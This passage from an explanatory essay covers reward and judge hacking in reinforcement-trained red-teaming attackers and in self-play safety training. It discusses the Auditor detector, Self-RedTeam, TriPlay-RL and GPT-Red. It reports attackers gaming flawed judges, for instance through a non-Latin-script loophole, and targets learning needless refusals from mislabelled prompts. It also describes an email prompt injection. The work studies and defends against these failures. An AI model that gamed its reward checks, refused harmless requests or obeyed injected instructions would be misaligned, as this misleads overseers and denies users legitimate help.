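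The trainer can instead label a random sample of apparent successes at several checkpoints. Suppose the judge marks 10%, 25% and 50% of attempts as successful at three checkpoints, and people find that 80%, 60% and 20% of those successes are real. The true success rates are then about 8%, 15% and 10%, so the second checkpoint is the best, even though the third has the highest reward. The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh sample of labels, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. Stopping at that checkpoint also means missing any real attacks that the attacker might have found later.

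### Adding judges or a detector

A trainer can require two judges to agree before giving any reward. If each judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly passes 2% of harmless replies, and their errors are independent, both will pass 81 of the 100 leaks in the earlier example and about 4 of the 9,900 harmless replies, which raises precision from 31% to 95%. But judges often make the same mistakes. If the second judge passes half of the harmless replies that the first one passed, 99 get through and precision is only 45%. The second judge also adds a model call to every attempt, and the trainer can no longer use it as an independent check.

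The detector in the last row of the table is a small classifier, the Auditor, that reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. Beigi and colleagues first trained a model called the Hacker to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by any means, while training the Auditor to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker earns the usual reward plus a term that falls when the Auditor rates an answer as a likely exploit, so it has to keep finding exploits that the Auditor misses.

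The Auditor needs examples of both good answers and exploits. The good answers come from human preference data. The exploits are Hacker answers that outscored the human-preferred answer but whose activations differed from the rejected answer's in a direction unlike the one that separates preferred from rejected answers. The Auditor's AUROC was 0.82 with exploits selected this way and 0.58 with randomly chosen negative examples.

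In the second stage, the Auditor stays fixed and reduces the reward of suspicious answers. If $A$ is its estimated probability that an answer is genuine, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ now sets how severe the reduction is. In a test on high-scoring answers, the average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, answers at those averages would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The reward model itself scored the two groups almost the same, at 0.91 and 0.89, and GPT-4, which read only the text, separated them less clearly than the Auditor did.

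The Auditor prevented most of the rise in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It did less well on cheating, which still rose from 3.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4 classified the cheating, so those figures also depend on a judge.

Nobody seems to have tested this method on a red-teaming attacker, but parts of it could apply. Suppose a detector for the code-word judge misses 7% of false passes and wrongly blocks 7% of real ones, error rates similar to those Beigi and colleagues report. In the earlier example, about 84 of the 90 real passes and 14 of the 198 false ones would remain, raising precision from 31% to 86%. If the attacker had learned to produce 1,980 false passes instead, the same detector would raise precision from 4% to only 38%.

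Several differences would make this harder in practice. The detector needs a judge whose activations the trainer can read, which rules out most commercial models. Red-teaming also has no ready-made preference data, so people would have to label real and false successes. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa (AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from code cheating was weak (0.55 to 0.62). A red-teaming detector would therefore probably need its own examples. If a judge doesn't know the code word, its activations are also unlikely to show that FALCON is a decoy.

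Beigi and colleagues argue that a fixed Auditor is enough in the second stage because ordinary training exploits the reward model less aggressively than the Hacker did. A red-teaming attacker might exploit its judge as aggressively as the Hacker did, so the detector used to catch judge hacking would probably need regular updates.

GRPO could also cancel the detector's reduction in reward. Suppose the only pass in a group of eight is a suspected exploit, and the detector cuts its reward from 1 to 0.044. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restores its advantage to about 2.5, the same as without the detector. Beigi and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't rescale rewards within a group. With GRPO, a trainer could leave suspicious attempts out of the group or add a constant to the standard deviation, as the Commonwealth Bank team did. Adding 0.1 would reduce the advantage to about 0.3.

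### New judges and new tasks

After training, a held-out judge can show whether the attacker's gains depend on the judge that rewarded it. The comparison needs both judges' pass rates from before training, because one judge may be stricter. If both passed 3% of replies before training, and the training judge now passes 40% while the held-out judge passes 25%, the gap is a sign of judge hacking. If the held-out judge had always passed about half as many replies as the training judge, a similar gap would be much weaker evidence. The held-out judge stops being held out once the trainer uses it to choose checkpoints or prompts, and it can't reveal mistakes that both judges share.

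Testing on held-out tasks can reveal problems that success during the search hides. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, searched for weaknesses in coding agents without using reinforcement learning. Their system stored explanations of why attacks worked, and every ten rounds a critic model checked for reward hacking, gaps in coverage and weak explanations. The team then froze the explanations and allowed only one attack attempt on each new task.

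In one setting, removing the critic lowered success only slightly during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered it from 75.6% to 57.8% on new tasks. Measuring success only during the search would therefore have greatly understated the critic's benefit.

The critic did several jobs, so this drop can't all be due to reward hacking. Removing the critic lowered average success rates across three target models by 11 to 13 points on a benchmark whose judge reads the record of what the agent did, but by only 0 to 4 points on two benchmarks with security checks or verifiable outcomes. We would expect this if the critic mainly filtered out judge errors, but success rates were also higher on the first benchmark, so they had more room to fall.

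### Auditing the successes

Reading a random sample of the judge's passes gives a direct estimate of precision. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and the judge passes 400, so the reported ASR, as a share of attempts, is 40%. People read 100 of the 400 and find that 60 are real. The corrected ASR is

$$0.40\times0.60=0.24.$$

A 95% interval for 60 out of 100 is about 50% to 69%, which gives a corrected ASR between 20% and 28%. The team would have to read about 400 replies to halve the width of that interval.

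This correction ignores real successes among the 600 replies that the judge rejected. If $r$ is the reported rate, $p$ the precision and $m$ the share of rejected replies that are real successes, the true rate is

$$rp+(1-r)m.$$

If 5% of the rejected replies are real leaks, the true rate is 27%, not 24%. People can estimate $m$ by also reading some rejected replies. If they read 100 and find no leaks, $m$ is probably below 3%, and the missed leaks add less than two points to the rate.

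Missed successes matter more when the reported rate is low. With a reported rate of 2% and the same 60% precision, the corrected rate is 1.2%. If 1% of the rejected replies are real leaks, the true rate is about 2.2%, almost twice the corrected rate.

A precision estimate applies only to the attacker and target that produced the sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 labelled replies for every combination of attack and target, because judges' accuracy varied between combinations. Outside labellers in that study also had to pass a ten-question quiz before starting. People labelling the replies should know the real code word but not which attacker produced each reply.

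The paper proposes a score for how far judges agree on a reply. If $p_x$ is the share of judges that call the reply harmful, the score is

$$1+p_x\log_2 p_x+(1-p_x)\log_2(1-p_x).$$

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. Low scores can help an auditor decide what to read first. But judges can be unanimous and wrong, so the auditor still has to estimate precision from a random sample.

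### How many flagged replies are enough?

When the judge passes several replies for one goal, the value of the extra ones depends on whether its errors are independent. If they are, and each reply has a probability $p$ of being real, the chance that at least one of $N$ is real is $1-(1-p)^N$. With a precision of 0.3 and five flagged replies, this is

$$1-0.7^5\approx0.83.$$

Errors on the same goal often aren't independent, because the replies answer similar prompts, come from the same target and go to the same judge. If the judge counts any description of a wading bird as a leak, it may wrongly pass all five replies. The table shows how much this matters when precision is 0.3. The middle column uses a beta-binomial model, in which precision varies from goal to goal, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two flagged replies for the same goal.

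| Flagged replies | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Errors all the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 53% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 69% | 30% |

In the last column, either every flagged reply for a goal is real or none is, so collecting more of them gives no more evidence that any are real. The judge's errors should be less correlated across replies to quite different prompts than across replies to one prompt. A person can also check a particular goal by reading the flagged replies until one proves real.

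### What a study should report

Readers can judge how far to trust a trained attacker's success rate if the study reports:

- the success criterion, the full rubric or program, and exactly what text the judge reads;
- every term in the reward, including bonuses and the KL weight, and what happens when a measurement fails;
- whether the judge that gave the reward also scored the final results or helped choose the checkpoint;
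- success per attempt and per goal, with the number of prompts, turns and replies allowed for each goal;
- human labels for random samples of passed and rejected replies, from the attacker before and after training;
- the corrected success rate with its interval, and the number of training runs behind it;
- for state checks, which parts of the environment the program inspects, and how often it records a success without an attack.

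## What changes when the target is trained against the attacker?

Training the target alongside the attacker lets developers find and fix failures at the same time. The attacker earns reward when an attack succeeds, and the target earns reward when it resists. Researchers call this self-play or co-training, whether one model plays both roles or two models train against each other.

### One verdict, two rewards

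In the simplest version, a single judge gives the target's completion $y$ a score $J(y)$ between 0 and 1, and that score sets both rewards:

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=J(y),\qquad R_{\text{target}}=1-J(y).$$

Suppose the code-word judge mistakes any description of a wading bird for a hint. The attacker asks an ordinary question about marshland, the target describes a wading bird in its answer, and the judge reports a leak. The attacker gets a reward of 1 even though its prompt was worthless, and the target gets 0 even though its answer was harmless. If the target's other seven replies in a GRPO group each earned 1, the marshland answer has an advantage of about −2.5, and after enough updates like this the target will avoid talking about birds.

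When only the attacker is training, the judge's false positives raise the attack success rate (ASR), and people can find them by reading the successful attacks. When the target trains too, it learns to stop giving the answers that the judge wrongly flags, so the ASR falls again. The remaining successes may look genuine, even though the target now refuses some harmless questions, such as ones about marshland.

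This gets worse as the target improves, because false positives account for more of its penalties as real leaks become rarer.

When the judge misses a leak, the attacker gets no reward for an attack that worked, and the target gets the same reward as it would for refusing. The target's reward therefore discourages only the leaks that the judge catches.

### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both attacker and target. In this method, called Self-RedTeam and first released in 2025, the model rewrites a harmful or benign request as an attack, then responds to it as the target. In both roles, it reasons privately before it writes.

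The paper proves that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the target's reply to any prompt scores at least zero. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. If some prompt drew a reply with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and the target would then do better by refusing, so they could not have been at equilibrium. But the score comes from a reward model, so the theorem only rules out harm that the reward model detects. The paper also acknowledges that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

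The reward used in training depends on WildGuard, an open-weight safety classifier that labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The target gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains $r_{\text{refusal}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses it for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. Both amounts are 1 in the table. The attacker's game reward is the target's with the sign reversed.

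| Prompt, as labelled | Target's reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Target's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Offers a safe alternative | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The refusal term discourages the target from refusing everything, but it depends on how WildGuard labels the prompt. If WildGuard labels a harmless question as harmful, the target gets a reward of 2 for refusing and 0 for answering, so it learns to refuse the question.

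The attacker could exploit this by making benign requests look harmful. A faithfulness term discourages this by adding $r_{\text{revision}}$ to the attacker's reward when the rewritten prompt has the same label as the original request, and subtracting it otherwise. When the target answers a benign request harmlessly, a wrong label raises the refusal term by $2r_{\text{refusal}}$ and lowers the faithfulness term by $2r_{\text{revision}}$. The faithfulness term therefore needs at least as much weight as the refusal term.

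The team trained five models and tested them on harmful and benign requests. For Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model still answered about 96% of the benign requests in XSTest, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. Compliance with WildJailbreak's benign requests fell for all five models. It fell by one to five percentage points for four of them, but from 99.2% to 80.6% for a Llama model without its original safety training.

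Benign examples and a refusal term didn't always prevent over-refusal. Without the private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 52.8% of benign requests, compared with 93.6% with the full method.

WildGuard was both the training judge and a scorer in the main evaluation, so Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think the gains are real. One comes from a test in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. The resulting model did better than the WildGuard-trained version on eight of 11 measures, the same on one, and slightly worse on two, both of which measured benign compliance.

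They also ran new attacks and had judges from outside the training loop score them. Against Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, which revises its prompts, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% as scored by the HarmBench classifier. The success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack scored by GPT-4o, fell only from 76% to 66%. I find this the most convincing evidence of the three, because neither the attacks nor the judges came from training. The third reason is that some benchmarks have predefined labels. Those labels only cover whether a request is harmful, so something still has to decide whether the reply refused it.

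### A separate reward for helpfulness

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and target as separate models, alternating between them every ten steps. On harmful goals, the target's reward is $1-\mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's multiplicative reward. On benign requests, the target's reward is a helpfulness score based on GPT-4.1's ratings of how well the reply addresses the request and how detailed it is. A target that refused everything would therefore get a perfect score on harmful goals but a poor one on benign requests.

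The helpfulness score doesn't correct mistakes in $\mathcal{A}$, because it applies only to the benign requests. Under the multiplicative rubric, a long lecture on how code words work can get an $\mathcal{A}$ of 0.5 without leaking anything. The target then gets a reward of 0.5 for the lecture and 1 for a flat refusal, so it learns to refuse even when it could give a safe and informative answer.

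The table shows the results for a Qwen2.5-7B target trained against attackers of two sizes. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts.

| Measure | Before training | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, ASR | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, ASR | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| XSTest, benign requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| WildJailbreak, benign requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

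Each benchmark's recommended classifier scored the attacks, so the final scores came from classifiers that were not used in training. The larger attacker produced a safer target, but that target failed to answer 11.2% of WildJailbreak's benign requests, up from 0.8% before training. The increase was much smaller on XSTest.

The paper claims better XSTest compliance than Self-RedTeam, which it puts at 82.8%. That number comes from a 2025 paper on a rival method. The revised Self-RedTeam paper reports 96.0% for the same base model, so the advantage may no longer exist.

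### Training the judge too

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a target and an evaluator in turn. The evaluator classifies the target's replies, and the target earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a simple refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, a safe and helpful reply to a harmful prompt earns less than a refusal.

The evaluator's training labels come from a panel of other models, because training it on its own labels could reinforce its mistakes. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and other models then separate refusals from helpful answers. People do almost none of the labelling, so the panel keeps the evaluator consistent with other models' judgements, which may differ from human ones.

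The panel's vote helps little when its members make the same mistakes, and the evaluator would then learn those mistakes as correct labels.

The evaluator's test set has a similar weakness. The team had Qwen3-8B write safe, unsafe and refusing replies, then kept only the replies for which a second automated labelling system agreed with the requested type. This filter removed the disputed cases, where a judge is most likely to be wrong. Experts checked the final set, but they couldn't restore the cases the filter had removed.

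Even on this easier set, the eight-billion-parameter evaluator was right only 64.3% of the time after training, up from 54.9%. A judge that misclassifies more than a third of clear cases is a poor source of reward for either model. The 14-billion-parameter evaluator started at 97.0% and reached 98.2%, so it had little room to improve. The paper doesn't explain the large gap between the two sizes.

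The 14-billion-parameter target's ASR fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. Tan and colleagues name GPT-5.2 as the outside judge for their attacker tests, but don't say what judged the target's replies on these benchmarks. They also report no test of over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. The target's scores in maths, coding, science and instruction-following barely changed, but those tests don't measure over-refusal. The researchers acknowledge that over-refusal is a risk, and that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors.

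### GPT-Red

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger version of self-play at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. They trained the attacker, which started as GPT-5.5, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker trained mostly on prompt injection, against many different targets.

The target has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. Let $V$ be 1 if the attack follows the rules, $S$ be 1 if it achieves its goal, and $C$ be 1 if the target completes the task. A simplified version of the two rewards is

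$$R_{\text{attacker}}=V\,S,\qquad R_{\text{target}}=(1-S)\,C.$$

Suppose the target is an agent summarising emails, and one of them tells it to send the word HERON to an outside address. If the target sends the word, the attacker earns 1 and the target earns 0. If it ignores the instruction and finishes the summary, the target earns 1 and the attacker earns 0. If it abandons the summary because the email looks suspicious, neither earns anything. The target therefore misses out on reward when it refuses unnecessarily in situations where attacks occur, which wouldn't happen if helpfulness were rewarded only on separate requests.

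The attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack, and only the final attack counts. Programs and language models first check that the final attack is valid, for example that it has the right format and length, and an invalid attack earns no reward.

For many direct injections, where the attack is in a chat message, a program checks for success, such as whether the target revealed a PIN. For requests for harmful content, a rubric measures how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise that score and the target to lower it. The team rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a translation or similar change, because the target would add nothing new.

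Even the programs had flaws that attackers learned to exploit. One program was meant to enforce a ban on symbols and pictograms, but it also rejected ordinary text in a non-Latin script. An attacker could win by getting the target to answer in a language that uses such a script. Wallace and colleagues call such ambiguous cases common tricks. A target trained against this trick could learn to avoid the language, although nobody had meant to ban it.

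OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the trained attacker succeeded in 84% of held-out scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that lead came from being able to query the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could test attacks first. The trained attacker also got a real vending-machine agent to lower a price, offer an expensive new item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Those are changes in the outside world, so they don't depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

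OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results depend heavily on which attacks are tested. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On a harder group of tests, which includes the strongest held-out attacks and types of tasks left out of training, its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It resisted 95.9% of injections that imitate the target's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

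The paper doesn't describe a separate judge for these final tests as a whole, though some depend less on a judge. In TensorTrust, for example, a program checks for a fixed phrase. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people. The automated grader recorded one successful attack, but human inspection showed that this was a grading error. When the attack success rate (ASR) is this close to zero, one grading error can account for every reported success.

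OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected. Neither the announcement nor the paper gives over-refusal figures, so readers can't compare the amount of over-refusal with that in the smaller studies.

### What a falling success rate can mean

During co-training, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker, the target and the judge. If it falls from 30% to 6%, the target may be safer, the attacker may have become weaker, or the target may have learned to leak in ways the judge misses. The invented figures below show how a tester could distinguish these explanations by saving copies of the attacker and target before and after training.

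| Test | Safer target | Weaker attacker | Target has learned the judge's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attacker, new target, scored by the judge | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| New attacker, old target, scored by the judge | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| Old attacker, new target, scored by the judge | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| New attacker, new target, labelled by people | 6% | 6% | 25% |

A target that refused every request could produce the same pattern as a safer one, so the tester would also have to send it benign requests.

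Wallace and colleagues ran a version of the attacker test in a smaller experiment. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved version of the target, so a weakening attacker can't explain the target's progress in that experiment. Tan and colleagues tested their attacker on models outside the training loop. Its success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8% over training, which also suggests the attacker was getting stronger.

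Training against a weak attacker can look successful even when the target has learned less. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if the attacker started untrained, the target soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. The resulting targets did worse on average on outside tests, with an attack success rate of 32.1% on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.8% for the full method. The size of that difference is very uncertain, because each version was run only three times and the untrained-attacker version had a standard deviation of 16.9 points.

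A strong attacker can also use too narrow a range of attacks for the target to learn much. Self-play should help, because a repeated tactic stops earning reward once the target has learned to resist it. In the Self-RedTeam experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. But the attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues still settled on a few framings, which may be why their target improved less on the unfamiliar DAN prompts.

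When the goal was in English, Bullwinkel and colleagues also set the target's reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply were non-Latin. Otherwise, the target might have earned reward and lowered its measured attack success rate by switching to a language in which the judge, GPT-4.1, was less likely to recognise harm.

GPT-5.6 did much better than GPT-5.1 on a test set of attacks that exploit ambiguity in the instructions or the reward program. Some of that gain may be real resistance, and some may come from learning how the program interprets an ambiguous rule. People would have to read the GPT-5.1 replies that the program marked as failures to find out how many were real violations.
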